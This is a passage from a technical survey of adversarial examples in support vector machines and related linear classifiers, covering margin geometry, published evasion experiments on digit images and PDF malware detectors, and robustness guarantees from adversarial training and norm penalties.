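# Adversarial examples in support vector machines and other maximum-margin classifiers

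## Maximum-margin classifiers and the distance to an error

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input, such as an image or an email, to one of several classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Most research on adversarial examples concerns neural networks. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (Wu and Yu, 2019), for example, describes changes to images that people cannot perceive but that reverse a network's prediction.

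Support vector machines (SVMs) are an older and much simpler family of classifiers. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, date them to a 1992 paper by Boser, Guyon and Vapnik, with roots in work by Vapnik and Lerner from 1963. In its basic form, an SVM separates two classes with a flat boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training points, the labelled examples that determine where the boundary goes. SVMs have adversarial examples too, even though one might expect such a boundary to leave plenty of room for small changes to the input. The geometry of a flat boundary is simple enough to work out exactly, so SVMs are useful for testing explanations that researchers have proposed for neural networks.

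### The distance from an input to the boundary

A linear classifier takes an input x that is a list of numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. It has a weight vector w, with one coefficient for each of those numbers, and an intercept b. Its score for x is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

The classifier assigns an input to one class if its score is positive and to the other if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. The weight vector is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, so raising the first coordinate of x by one raises the score by w₁, whatever the value of x.

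Adding a perturbation r to the input x changes the score by w·r. To bring x to the boundary, r must cancel the score, so w·r = −f(x). How small r can be depends on the norm used to measure its size, and three norms recur in this literature. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of r. The largest-coordinate norm is the biggest absolute change to any single coordinate. The sum-of-coordinates norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates.

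Each of these has a dual norm, which applies to w. Xu and colleagues define it as the largest value that w·r can take when r has size at most one. In other words, it is the largest change in score that a perturbation of size one can cause. A perturbation of size s then changes the score by at most s times the dual norm of w, and nothing smaller than |f(x)| divided by that norm can reach the boundary. A perturbation of exactly that size does reach it, provided it points in the most effective direction. Hence

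distance from x to the boundary = |f(x)| / (dual norm of w).

*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves this formula for a family of norms that includes these three. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the most effective direction is along w, perpendicular to the boundary. Under the largest-coordinate norm, an attacker can change every coordinate by the full allowance at once, each in the direction that its weight makes harmful, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. Franceschi and colleagues picture this as a cube that grows around x until one of its corners touches the boundary. Under the sum-of-coordinates norm, the attacker does best to use the whole allowance on the coordinate whose weight has the largest absolute value, and the dual norm is that absolute value.

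The smallest Euclidean perturbation is therefore r = −f(x)·w/‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm of w. Su, Li and Cui (2022) derive this formula for linear SVMs in *Optimization Models and Interpretations for Three Types of Adversarial Perturbations*. They add that this r puts the input on the boundary, where its class is ambiguous, so an attack has to go slightly further.

For example, in two dimensions, let w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

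| Norm of the perturbation | Dual norm of w | Distance | Nearest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Largest coordinate | 3 + 4 = 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (0.14, 1.14) |
| Sum of coordinates | 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (3, −1) |

Multiplying w and b by ten does not move the boundary, since 30x₁ + 40x₂ − 50 is zero at the same points as 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. The score of x becomes 200 and the dual norms become 50, 70 and 40, so the distances are still 4, 2.86 and 5. An attacker therefore has to move x just as far as before, even though the gradient is ten times as large.

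The distance to an error depends on the score as well as the size of the gradient. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, write that a large ‖w‖ facilitates adversarial examples, which is true if the scores stay the same but not if they grow in proportion to ‖w‖. In their analysis of neural networks with piecewise linear outputs, they account for both quantities and show that the adversarial perturbation is small if the score is small or the sensitivity to the input is high.

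The choice of norm is harder to settle. One argument for the largest-coordinate norm is that digital devices round off changes below some threshold, so an attacker can alter every pixel by less than that without being noticed. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this choice reasonable but arbitrary, because human observers also respond to how many pixels have changed. It treats the choice as a technicality, except that the norm determines the direction of the attack, which is along w for the Euclidean norm and along the signs of the weights for the largest-coordinate norm. The norm also matters for whether a maximum-margin classifier is robust, because a classifier that maximizes distances in one norm need not do so in another.

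### Support vector machines

The margin of a point is its distance to the decision boundary, with a minus sign if the classifier gets the point wrong. With class labels y of +1 and −1, the margin is y·f(x) divided by the dual norm of w. The minimum margin is the smallest margin in the training set. The average margin is the mean over the training set or a separate test set. Wu and Yu average the distances without the minus sign, which gives the same number when the classifier makes no errors.

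The word "margin" has other uses in this literature. Yu (2021) warns in the lecture notes *Support Vector Machines (SVM)* that people sometimes use it for the raw product y·f(x), which is harmless only while the size of w stays fixed. Cortes and Vapnik (cited below) use it for the full gap between the two classes, which is twice the minimum margin as defined here.

Suppose the training set is linearly separable, meaning that some flat boundary puts every point on its correct side. Then infinitely many do, since one can always tilt or shift a separating boundary a little. The hard-margin SVM is the one with the largest minimum margin in the Euclidean norm. To find it, Yu first removes the ambiguity of scale. Because w and b can grow or shrink together without moving the boundary, one may fix their scale so that the training point nearest the boundary scores exactly 1 on its own side. The minimum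 margin is then 1/‖w‖, and making it large is the same as making ‖w‖ small. The problem becomes:

minimize ½‖w‖² subject to y·(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point.

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, note that this problem has a unique solution. Training points that score exactly 1 on their own side are the support vectors, and the solution w is a weighted combination of them alone. Moving the other points would not change the classifier, as long as they stayed outside the empty strip around the boundary. Yu proves that the boundary is also the perpendicular bisector of the shortest segment joining the smallest convex regions around each class.

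Suppose a training set has just two points, (3, 4) in the positive class and (0, 0) in the negative class. The classifier above, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, separates them at distances of 4 and 1, so its minimum margin is 1. Dividing its weights and intercept by five reduces the lowest score to 1 and gives ‖w‖ = 1. The hard-margin SVM instead puts the boundary halfway between the points, with w = (0.24, 0.32) and b = −1, so ‖w‖ = 0.4 and both margins are 2.5. When the lowest score is 1, the minimum margin is 1/‖w‖, so a smaller gradient means a larger minimum margin. The average margin is 2.5 for both classifiers, which shows that the minimum can improve considerably without any change in the average.

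Real training sets are often not separable, and even where they are, one mislabelled point can dictate the whole boundary. Cortes and Vapnik therefore introduced the soft-margin SVM, which gives each training point a slack ξ ≥ 0, the amount by which it may fall short of a score of 1. In the usual modern form the problem is:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C·(sum of all ξ) subject to y·(w·x + b) ≥ 1 − ξ for every training point.

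A slack between 0 and 1 means that the point is on the correct side but inside the strip, and a slack above 1 means an error. Ideally one would minimize the number of errors, but Cortes and Vapnik point out that this problem is NP-complete, so no fast algorithm for it is known, and they penalize the total slack instead. The constant C sets the weight of this penalty. When C is small, slack adds little to the objective, and the solution is strongly regularized, with a small w and a wide strip that contains many training points. When C is large enough and the data are separable, the soft-margin SVM coincides with the hard-margin one. With a small C, it is not guaranteed to have the largest minimum margin, even on data that a hard-margin SVM could separate.

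SVMs can also produce curved boundaries. Cortes and Vapnik map the inputs into a space with many more dimensions, in one case about a billion, and find a flat boundary there. A function called a kernel makes this feasible by computing the dot product of two mapped inputs without mapping them. A kernel SVM maximizes the margin in the mapped space, and the formula in the previous section does not convert that margin into a distance in pixels.

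### Logistic regression ends at the same boundary

Logistic regression, another standard way to train a linear classifier, minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−s)) over the training points, where s is a point's score, positive if the point is on the correct side. This loss has no explicit margin term, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that on any linearly separable data set, minimizing it by gradient descent (repeated small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest) converges in direction to the hard-margin SVM. The result holds from any starting point, for any sufficiently small step size, and for other smooth losses whose tail falls off exponentially. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach one particular solution among many that fit the data equally well.

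On separable data, scaling up a separating w always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite w, and w keeps growing. Each training point's influence on w is roughly e^(−s), where s is the point's score. A point with a score of 10 therefore has about 22,000 times as much influence as one with a score of 20, and the gap widens as the scores grow. In the limit, w becomes a weighted combination of only the points nearest the boundary, which is the condition that characterizes the SVM solution.

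More precisely, after t steps the weight vector equals log t times the SVM's weight vector, plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets and otherwise grows far more slowly than log t. Training therefore performs the rescaling from the example above, so the gradient of the score grows without limit while the distances to the boundary converge.

Because of this theorem, experiments on logistic regression trained for a long time also bear on maximum-margin classifiers, and Wu and Yu use the theorem this way. Convergence is very slow, however. The gap in direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, and a classifier with no training errors and a tiny loss may still be some way from the SVM. The theorem also assumes a classifier without an intercept. Adding a constant coordinate to every input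 supplies one, but the limit then minimizes ‖w‖² + b² rather than ‖w‖², which gives a slightly different boundary.

The boundary also depends on the training algorithm. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues, the optimizer Adam, which adapts its step size to each coordinate, had not reached the maximum-margin solution after two million passes through a small data set, whereas plain gradient descent approached it as predicted. They also cite earlier results on coordinate descent, which adjusts one weight at a time and underlies the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. With small enough steps, it converges to the classifier with the largest minimum score relative to the sum of the absolute weights. By the distance formula, that classifier maximizes the minimum margin in the largest-coordinate norm. The term "maximum-margin classifier" therefore covers several different boundaries, and the hard-margin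 SVM is the one that maximizes the Euclidean margin.

### Two accounts of adversarial examples

The gradient-norm account attributes classifiers' vulnerability to outputs that change too steeply with the input. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) argues for this account and reports a one-to-one empirical relationship between the average size of a network's gradients and its vulnerability. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Petersen and Zech prove that if an input scores at least s on the correct side, and the score nowhere changes faster than rate L, then no perturbation smaller than s/L can produce an error.

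The relationship in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability* concerns the gradient of the training loss, which differs from the gradient of the score. For logistic regression, the loss gradient has Euclidean norm ‖w‖/(1 + e^s), where s is the score. In the example with a score of 20, this is about 0.00000001. The tenfold rescaling shrinks it by more than seventy orders of magnitude, even though the score gradient grows tenfold and the boundary does not move. Either gradient can therefore serve as a measure of vulnerability only among classifiers whose scores are on a comparable scale. For linear classifiers, the paper's account is best read as a claim about the dual norm of w at a given score.

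According to the margin account, classifiers are vulnerable because their boundary lies too close to the data. For a linear classifier, this nearly restates the problem, since the margin of a correctly classified point is the size of the smallest perturbation that brings it to the boundary. The account is more informative when it specifies which margins are too small and why training leaves them small. Wu and Yu, for instance, hold that the average margin indicates more about robustness than the minimum margin.

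The hard-margin SVM is a test of both accounts. It requires every training point to score at least 1 on its own side, which puts all separating classifiers on a common scale and makes their gradients comparable. Among the linear classifiers that meet this requirement, the hard-margin SVM has the smallest gradient and the largest minimum margin, both in the Euclidean norm. Its adversarial examples therefore cannot result from a gradient steeper than the training data required, or from a boundary that some other linear classifier would have kept further from its nearest training point.

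## Attacks on support vector machines: what the experiments found

Attacks on linear classifiers are about ten years older than the research on deep networks that made adversarial examples famous. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces them to spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues showed in 2004, as did Lowd and Meek soon afterwards, that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a linear filter without making it much harder to read.

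Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped that assumption. They gave efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear filter to attack it, and demonstrated them on real spam data. They measured the attacker's changes with a sum-of-coordinates norm that gives each feature its own weight.

### Lowering the score within a budget

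This early work concerned linear filters in general. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked SVMs, both linear and with kernels. Their attacker starts from a malicious input x₀, to which the classifier gives a positive score, and solves the problem

minimize f(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max,

where d is a distance that suits the application and d_max is the attacker's budget. An attacker who only wanted an error could stop just past the boundary. Biggio and colleagues let the attacker continue until the budget runs out, because a defender could catch inputs that have barely crossed by shifting the threshold a little.

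The attacker lowers the score f(x) by gradient descent, moving x back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. The search stops when a step lowers the score only slightly. Every step has the same direction for a linear classifier, but the direction varies from point to point for a kernel SVM, and the descent can get stuck far from any training data, at a point that the classifier still labels malicious. Biggio and colleagues therefore add an optional second term, which they call mimicry. The attacker then minimizes f(x) − λ·p(x), where p(x) estimates how densely legitimate examples lie around x, and λ sets the weight of this term.

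Their first demonstration uses MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits stored as grey images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. They trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, and attacked a 3 that it classified correctly. The attack could change the image by at most 5,000 grey levels in total, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white at 255 levels each. Without mimicry, the score quickly fell below zero. The altered image only weakly resembled a 7, but the SVM reliably classified it as one. With mimicry, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of the two digits. The demonstration covers only one image and gives no error rate.

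This SVM was probably the hard-margin one, although the setting C = 1 suggests a soft margin. A hundred images in 784 dimensions are almost always linearly separable. The hard-margin weight vector w is a combination of support vectors whose coefficients add up to ‖w‖²/2 within each class, and the soft-margin problem differs only in capping each coefficient at C. The cap therefore has no effect if ‖w‖² is at most 2C. For C = 1, this condition holds when the minimum margin is at least 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is small compared with the usual distance between images of different digits.

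### Malware detection

In their second experiment, Biggio and colleagues measured how well classifiers told malicious PDF files from legitimate ones, using 500 of each. They described each file by about 100 counts of items in its structure, capping each count at 100. They split the files at random into 500 for training and 500 for testing, repeated this five times and averaged the results. In each case they set the threshold so that the classifier wrongly flagged 0.5% of the legitimate files, and they recorded the share of malicious files it missed.

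Adding content to such a file is easy, but removing content can break it. Biggio and colleagues therefore allowed only additions, up to 50, and used the number of additions as the distance. The altered file is still malicious because its malicious content remains, whereas someone has to judge whether a heavily altered image of a 3 still shows a 3.

An attacker who knew the linear SVM got almost every malicious file past it with 5 to 10 additions, both at C = 1 and at C = 100. The attack kept raising the count whose weight did most to make a file look legitimate, and moved to the next only when that count reached its limit. The distance formula predicts this for the sum-of-coordinates norm, but an SVM maximizes its margin in a different norm.

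With C = 100, the soft-margin SVM is the same as the hard-margin SVM on any separable training set whose minimum margin is at least 0.07, a small fraction of the change made by a single addition. Biggio and colleagues do not report whether their training files were separable. If they were, the experiment probably came close to testing a hard-margin SVM, and the SVM with C = 100 was no safer than the one with C = 1.

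SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF, or Gaussian) kernel were harder to evade than linear SVMs. The kernel's value falls as the distance between two inputs grows, so each support vector mainly influences the scores of nearby inputs. Part of the advantage came from a weakness in the attack. When Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term, the attacker evaded one of these SVMs much more often than with plain gradient descent. Against the linear SVM, mimicry only hindered the attacker, because it led away from the most direct route.

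An attacker who did not know the classifier succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge of it. Biggio and colleagues gave this attacker only 100 sample files, labelled by the target classifier. The attacker trained a substitute SVM on these files, designed the attack against the substitute, and then used the altered files on the target.

### One perturbation for many inputs

The direction of the best attack on a linear SVM depends on the class of the input and on nothing else about it. Su and colleagues use this to derive perturbations that work on many inputs at once. For inputs that the SVM puts in the positive class, the best shared perturbation of Euclidean length ξ is

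r = −ξ·w/‖w‖.

The perturbation lowers every positive-class score by ξ‖w‖, so it flips exactly those inputs that lie less than ξ from the boundary. For the negative class, the sign is reversed. A plot of the share of flipped inputs against ξ therefore also shows how the distances to the boundary are distributed.

A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every input. With two classes, it cannot flip the predictions for both, since a shift that moves positive inputs towards the boundary moves negative inputs away from it. The attacker does best to target the larger class, and the share of predictions changed cannot exceed that class's share of the inputs. With more classes, Su and colleagues prove that a universal perturbation must leave at least one class unchanged, so the limit is one minus the smallest class's share. They approach this limit by adding a multiple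 of the smallest class's weight vector, which pushes images from all the other classes towards that class.

They tested the formulas on soft-margin SVMs for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 3,072 values each. The lengths below are Euclidean, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Task | Average length of an image | Average smallest perturbation | Length of universal perturbation | Predictions it changed |
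|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 against 1 | 8.79 | 1.74 | 3 | 53.66% |
| CIFAR-10, dog against truck | 30.45 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 52.93% |
| MNIST, ten classes | 9.30 | 0.20 | 1 | 90.48% |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 29.97 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 89.60% |

The smallest perturbation that makes the classifier mistake a 0 for a 1, or the reverse, is on average a fifth as long as the image. A perturbation of that size is visible, but a person would still read the digit correctly. With ten classes the figure drops to about 2%, because the attacker can choose the nearest of nine boundaries. For dogs and trucks it is 0.4%. A perturbation of length 0.13, spread evenly over 3,072 values, changes each by about 0.0023, less than the step of 0.0039 between neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file.

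The universal perturbations come close to their theoretical limits. In the test set of 0s and 1s, 1,135 of the 2,115 images (53.66%) are 1s, so at length 3 the perturbation changed the prediction for nearly every 1. In the ten-class tasks, the limit is about 90%.

The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence than they look. Su and colleagues count changed predictions even for images the SVM had already misclassified, and a linear classifier on raw colour pixels tends to make many mistakes. A boundary that runs through the middle of the data will also be close to most of it. This objection applies less to the result for 0s and 1s, because those digits are easy to tell apart. The distances are also much larger for that pair.

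### Logistic and softmax regression

The best-known results on linear classifiers come from models other than SVMs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, with an error rate of 1.6%. They then changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, according to the sign of its weight. This is the most effective attack when no pixel may change by more than that amount, and it raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of signs looks like noise, and they remark that a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

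They also attacked a softmax regression, which extends logistic regression to all ten digits. With the same limit of 0.25, its error rate reached 99.9%, and its average confidence in its answers was 79.3%. A neural network in the same test had a lower error rate of 89.4%, but its average confidence was 97.6%.

A change of 0.25 per pixel is large. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should tolerate it because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank, and people can still read the altered digits easily. But changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 7, about three quarters of the average length of an MNIST image. The universal perturbation that changed 90% of predictions in the ten-class SVM of Su and colleagues had length 1. Error rates near 100% at 0.25 therefore show that these models fail on digits people can still read, but show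 little about how small a change would be enough.

How closely these two models resemble an SVM depends on their training. Soudry and colleagues proved that logistic regression approaches the hard-margin SVM if the training set is separable and training continues long enough. Neither condition follows from an error rate of 1.6%, and a softmax regression on all ten digits is even further from the two-class case. Both models are best treated as close relatives of the maximum-margin classifier. The direct evidence on SVMs comes from Biggio and colleagues and from Su and colleagues.

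The same caution applies to Andrej Karpathy's blog post *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015), in which he trained a softmax classifier on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, each reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. To make the classifier label a picture as a goldfish, he added a fraction of the goldfish weights to the picture. Barely visible changes produced almost any label he wanted. Karpathy writes that linear SVMs have the same flaw, but he did not test one. His best classifier was also right only 3.0% of the time, so for nearly all pictures an attack had no correct label to change.

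Karpathy noticed that stronger regularization made the classifier harder to fool but less accurate, with accuracy falling to 1.6% for the smoothest weights. He attributed this resistance to smaller weights, which force an attacker to change the image more to move the score by a given amount. That matters to an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer, as he did, but rescaling the weights does not affect the smallest change that causes an error.

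### Evaluations from 2026

Recent tests of SVMs have mostly concerned kernels. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) compared kernel SVMs and related models with neural networks on several image datasets. They measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that stay correctly classified under every perturbation up to a given size. In practice, researchers can only measure the share that survives the attacks they try, so the team ran two gradient-based attacks and reported the worse result. They also ran an attack that needs no gradients, to check whether the models only appeared robust because their gradients were uninformative, and found no sign of this in the kernel SVMs.

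On three datasets of small greyscale images, SVMs with Gaussian or Laplacian kernels kept more of their accuracy under attack than ordinarily trained networks did. Like the Gaussian kernel, the Laplacian kernel falls off with the distance between two inputs, but it has a sharp peak where they coincide. The result agrees with Biggio and colleagues' finding that the RBF kernel gave more protection than a linear SVM, although the comparison here is with networks.

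This protection still fails when the changes are large enough. On KMNIST, a set of characters from classical Japanese texts, Yadav and colleagues allowed changes of up to 40 grey levels out of 255 per pixel. Robust accuracy was 16.2% for the Gaussian SVM, 20.1% and 28.0% for two networks trained on adversarial examples, and 73.4% for logistic regression with the same Gaussian kernel. On unaltered images, however, the logistic regression was less accurate than almost all the other models. It also differed from the SVM in its loss and in how the researchers tuned it, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of maximizing the margin.

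Yadav and colleagues also found that smoother kernels were less robust, and that robustness rose when each training point influenced a smaller neighbourhood. The choice of kernel may explain part of their disagreement with a 2021 thesis by Wang, which they cite as finding that neither linear nor Gaussian SVMs are robust. Yadav and colleagues did not test a linear SVM. They also acknowledge that their attacks were designed for neural networks and might overstate the robustness of kernel models, though they think this unlikely.

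*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) tests attacks on systems that recognize people by their brain signals, including a linear SVM with C = 1. On recordings of people at rest, the SVM accepted between 74% and 84% of the attacker's forged signals, but its error rate before any attack was already between 47% and 51%, about the same as guessing. On recordings made during tasks, its error rate before any attack was as low as 0.6% to 1.4%, and in one such case it accepted only about 1% of the forgeries. The attacker chose from a fixed set of manipulations, such as mixing channels or altering frequencies, and did not use the SVM's weights to compute the most damaging direction.

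## The margin as a guarantee, and what it leaves uncovered

For the points in the training set, maximizing the margin is provably the best defence a linear classifier can have against one kind of attack. The success of attacks on SVMs therefore does not show that it is a poor defence.

### The best boundary when every training point can move

Suppose an attacker can move each training point by up to a Euclidean distance ε, and we want a linear classifier that still classifies every point correctly. For any linear classifier, the worst move reduces a point's margin by exactly ε. Subtracting the same amount from every margin does not change which classifier has the largest minimum margin, so the best choice is still the hard-margin SVM. It withstands the attack on every training point if ε is smaller than its minimum margin, and no linear classifier does if ε is larger. *Convergence and Margin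 of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) describes the maximum-margin classifier as the most robust model against perturbations of bounded Euclidean length.

Salehi and Hassibi (2020), in *Robustifying Binary Classification to Adversarial Perturbation*, prove the same result from the SVM's optimization problem. They look for the smallest w that satisfies

y·(w·x) ≥ 1 + ε‖w‖ for every training point,

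so that each point still scores at least 1 after the worst move. The solution is the SVM's own weight vector divided by 1 − ε‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the norm of the SVM's weights. Their classifiers have no intercept, but the same rescaling works with one. In the earlier example with training points at (3, 4) and (0, 0), the SVM has w = (0.24, 0.32) and b = −1. Protection against moves of length 1 requires dividing both by 0.6, which gives w = (0.4, 0.53) and b = −1.67. The gradient is two thirds larger, but the boundary has not moved.

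Adversarial training perturbs the training inputs at each step to make the current classifier do as badly as possible. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) proves that gradient descent with Euclidean perturbations smaller than the margin converges in direction to the hard-margin SVM, as ordinary training does. Adversarial training can converge much faster. It needs only about four times as many steps to halve the error in direction, whereas ordinary training needs the square of the number already taken. This speed-up depends on setting the perturbation size ε just below the margin, which one would have to know in advance.

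### A norm penalty as protection against a shared disturbance

When no flat boundary separates the training set, some points are on the wrong side before any attack, and the argument above does not apply. Xu and colleagues cover this case. Their adversary has a budget c for the whole training set and may divide it among the points in any way, provided that the sizes of all the moves add up to at most c. The learner chooses w and b to minimize the total slack after the worst such disturbance. Their theorem states that this is equivalent to minimizing

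c·(dual norm of w) + (sum of all slacks on the undisturbed data).

For the Euclidean norm, this is a soft-margin SVM that uses ‖w‖ instead of ½‖w‖². Xu and colleagues note that the two forms give the same classifiers once the constant is adjusted.

The proof fixes any w and b and shows that the worst disturbance adds exactly c times the dual norm of w to the total slack. It has two steps:

1. The disturbance can add at least this much. Because the data are not separable, some training point is on the wrong side. Its slack is already positive, so any further drop in its score adds the same amount to its slack. If the adversary spends the whole budget on this point, its score drops by c times the dual norm of w.
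2. The disturbance cannot add more. A point that receives a fraction α of the budget gains at most α·c times the dual norm in slack, and the fractions add up to at most one.

Since this holds for every w and b, the two problems have the same solutions. On non-separable data, penalizing a steep score is therefore equivalent to protecting the training points against this disturbance. The first step fails for a classifier that gives every point a score well above 1, because the adversary must use part of the budget before creating any slack. The penalty then overstates the damage, so the theorem does not cover the hard-margin SVM.

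The protection is also much weaker than it may sound, because all the training points share one budget. Comparing the two forms of the penalty shows that a soft-margin SVM with solution w corresponds to a budget of c = ‖w‖/C. If C = 1 and ‖w‖ = 1, for example, the budget is 1, which, spread evenly over a thousand training points, allows each to move by 0.001.

Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they consider independent budgets too conservative. If each of m points could move by c independently, the moves could add up to mc, and the matching penalty could be up to m times larger. A shared budget is reasonable for random noise, which rarely pushes every point in its most harmful direction at once. But an attacker who alters inputs after training has no shared budget and can push each input in its worst direction.

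### An attack on every point enters each point's loss

When every point can move by ε, the damage no longer takes the form of one penalty added to the total. It lowers each score by ε times the dual norm of w, and how much this matters depends on the score. Goodfellow and colleagues work this out for logistic regression with changes of up to ε per input, where the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. A point with score s on its correct side then has the loss

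log(1 + e^(−(s − ε‖w‖₁))).

(The formula printed in their paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the class label, which would make the attack helpful for one of the two classes. The version here follows from their derivation.)

Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training with L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average loss. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ = 2. For a point with a score of 10, the attack raises the loss by only 0.0003, because the point is still classified correctly by a wide margin. For a misclassified point with a score of −1, it raises the loss by 1.7. Weight decay with coefficient ε adds 2 regardless of the scores. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore describe weight decay as more "worst case" than adversarial training, because its penalty remains even when the margins are good. They also warn that adversarial training worsens underfitting in a model that already underfits.

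Goodfellow and colleagues' experimental support comes from a neural network. On MNIST, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but weight decay on the first layer with a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundred times smaller, left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training set. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but brought no benefit. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that weight decay overestimates the possible damage even more when there are several layers, so part of the gap is specific to networks, and the comparison does not show that a penalty is a hundred times too strong for a linear classifier.

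With the SVM's hinge loss, a small attack of size ε adds ε times the dual norm of the weights for each point that already has slack, and nothing for points that score comfortably above 1. The attack therefore acts like a norm penalty whose strength is ε times the number of points with slack, so it weakens as the classifier improves. Li and colleagues find a sharper transition for a classifier trained on separable data with the exponential loss e^(−s). While ε is below the maximum margin, measured in the attack's norm, the weights grow without bound and only their direction converges. Once ε exceeds that margin, adversarial training has a single finite solution, which is the same as that of ordinary training with a norm penalty of some strength.

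### What the guarantee says about new inputs

All these results concern the training points, but an attacker usually starts from a new input. If a new input lies within the minimum margin of a training point of the same class, the hard-margin SVM classifies it correctly. However, this correct classification is guaranteed only against perturbations smaller than the minimum margin minus the distance between the two points.

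Xu and colleagues use the same idea to explain why SVMs work on new data. They treat the test set as a disturbed copy of the training set, pairing test points with training points of the same class at most c away. Their bound on the error rate combines the share of unpaired test points, the penalty c‖w‖, and the average slack in training. For any fixed c, the unpaired share tends to zero as the training set grows.

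The theorem describes the limit as the training set grows, and its proof is of little use at realistic sample sizes. The proof divides the input space into small cubes and needs more training points than there are cubes. With 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and c = 2.8, each cube has sides of 0.1, so there are 10^784 cubes per class. Images fill only a tiny part of this space, so the pairing should work far better in practice than the proof guarantees. However, the theorem bounds ordinary errors, and it uses up the SVM's tolerance for disturbance in covering the natural differences between training and test data.

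Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, show that learning a robust linear classifier can take far more training data than learning an accurate one. They cite a classical result from Vapnik that the expected error of a hard-margin SVM is at most proportional to ρ²/n, where n is the number of training points and ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the margin. This bound does not depend on d, the number of input features. Robust error also counts points whose classification an attacker can change by moving them a distance of up to r. For every learning algorithm and every n, they prove that there is a data distribution with a moderate ρ on which the expected robust error is at least proportional to d/n, even though some linear classifier has zero robust error on it.

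The difficult distributions are those for which only one boundary keeps every possible input at least r away, although any boundary between the classes would be enough for accuracy alone. To find that one boundary, the learner needs examples from the very edges of the two classes, and the number of examples it needs grows with d.

The difficulty disappears if the classes are further apart than the attack requires. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove this for a variant of the perceptron, an algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. Their variant attacks each training point before checking it, and its expected robust error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, with no separate dependence on d. The lower bound therefore describes worst cases, and whether real data resemble them depends on how far the gap between the classes exceeds the attack.

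### A Euclidean margin under other attacks

The guarantee also holds in only one norm. Suppose a classifier has 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, and a point lies at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the boundary. The point's distance from the boundary in other norms depends on how the weights are distributed.

| Weights | Euclidean distance | Largest-coordinate distance | Sum-of-coordinates distance |
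|---|---|---|---|
| Equal size on all 784 inputs | 2.8 | 0.1 | 78.4 |
| All on one input | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If a linear classifier gives 784 pixels equal weights, the sum of the absolute weights is √784 = 28 times their Euclidean norm. An image at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the boundary can then reach it through a faint change of 0.1 to every pixel. The absolute changes add up to 78.4, which is the smallest total that reaches the boundary. If all the weight is on one pixel and the distance is still 2.8, the classifier is 28 times harder to attack through small changes to every pixel, but 28 times easier to attack through a large change to one.

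The SVM's objective depends only on the Euclidean norm of w, so it does not distinguish between these two cases. The SVM can therefore be vulnerable to small changes in every pixel even though it has the largest possible Euclidean margin.

### Kernels and the step back to the input space

Xu and colleagues extend their theorem to the mapped space in which a kernel SVM has its margin, again for data that are not separable there. With a Gaussian kernel, the mapped data are always separable, so the norm penalty is only an upper bound on the damage.

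An attacker changes the input itself, so the remaining question is how far its mapped version moves. Xu and colleagues show that for most common kernels a small change to the input causes only a small move in the mapped space. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, changing the input by a distance δ moves its image by

√(2 − 2e^(−δ²/(2σ²))).

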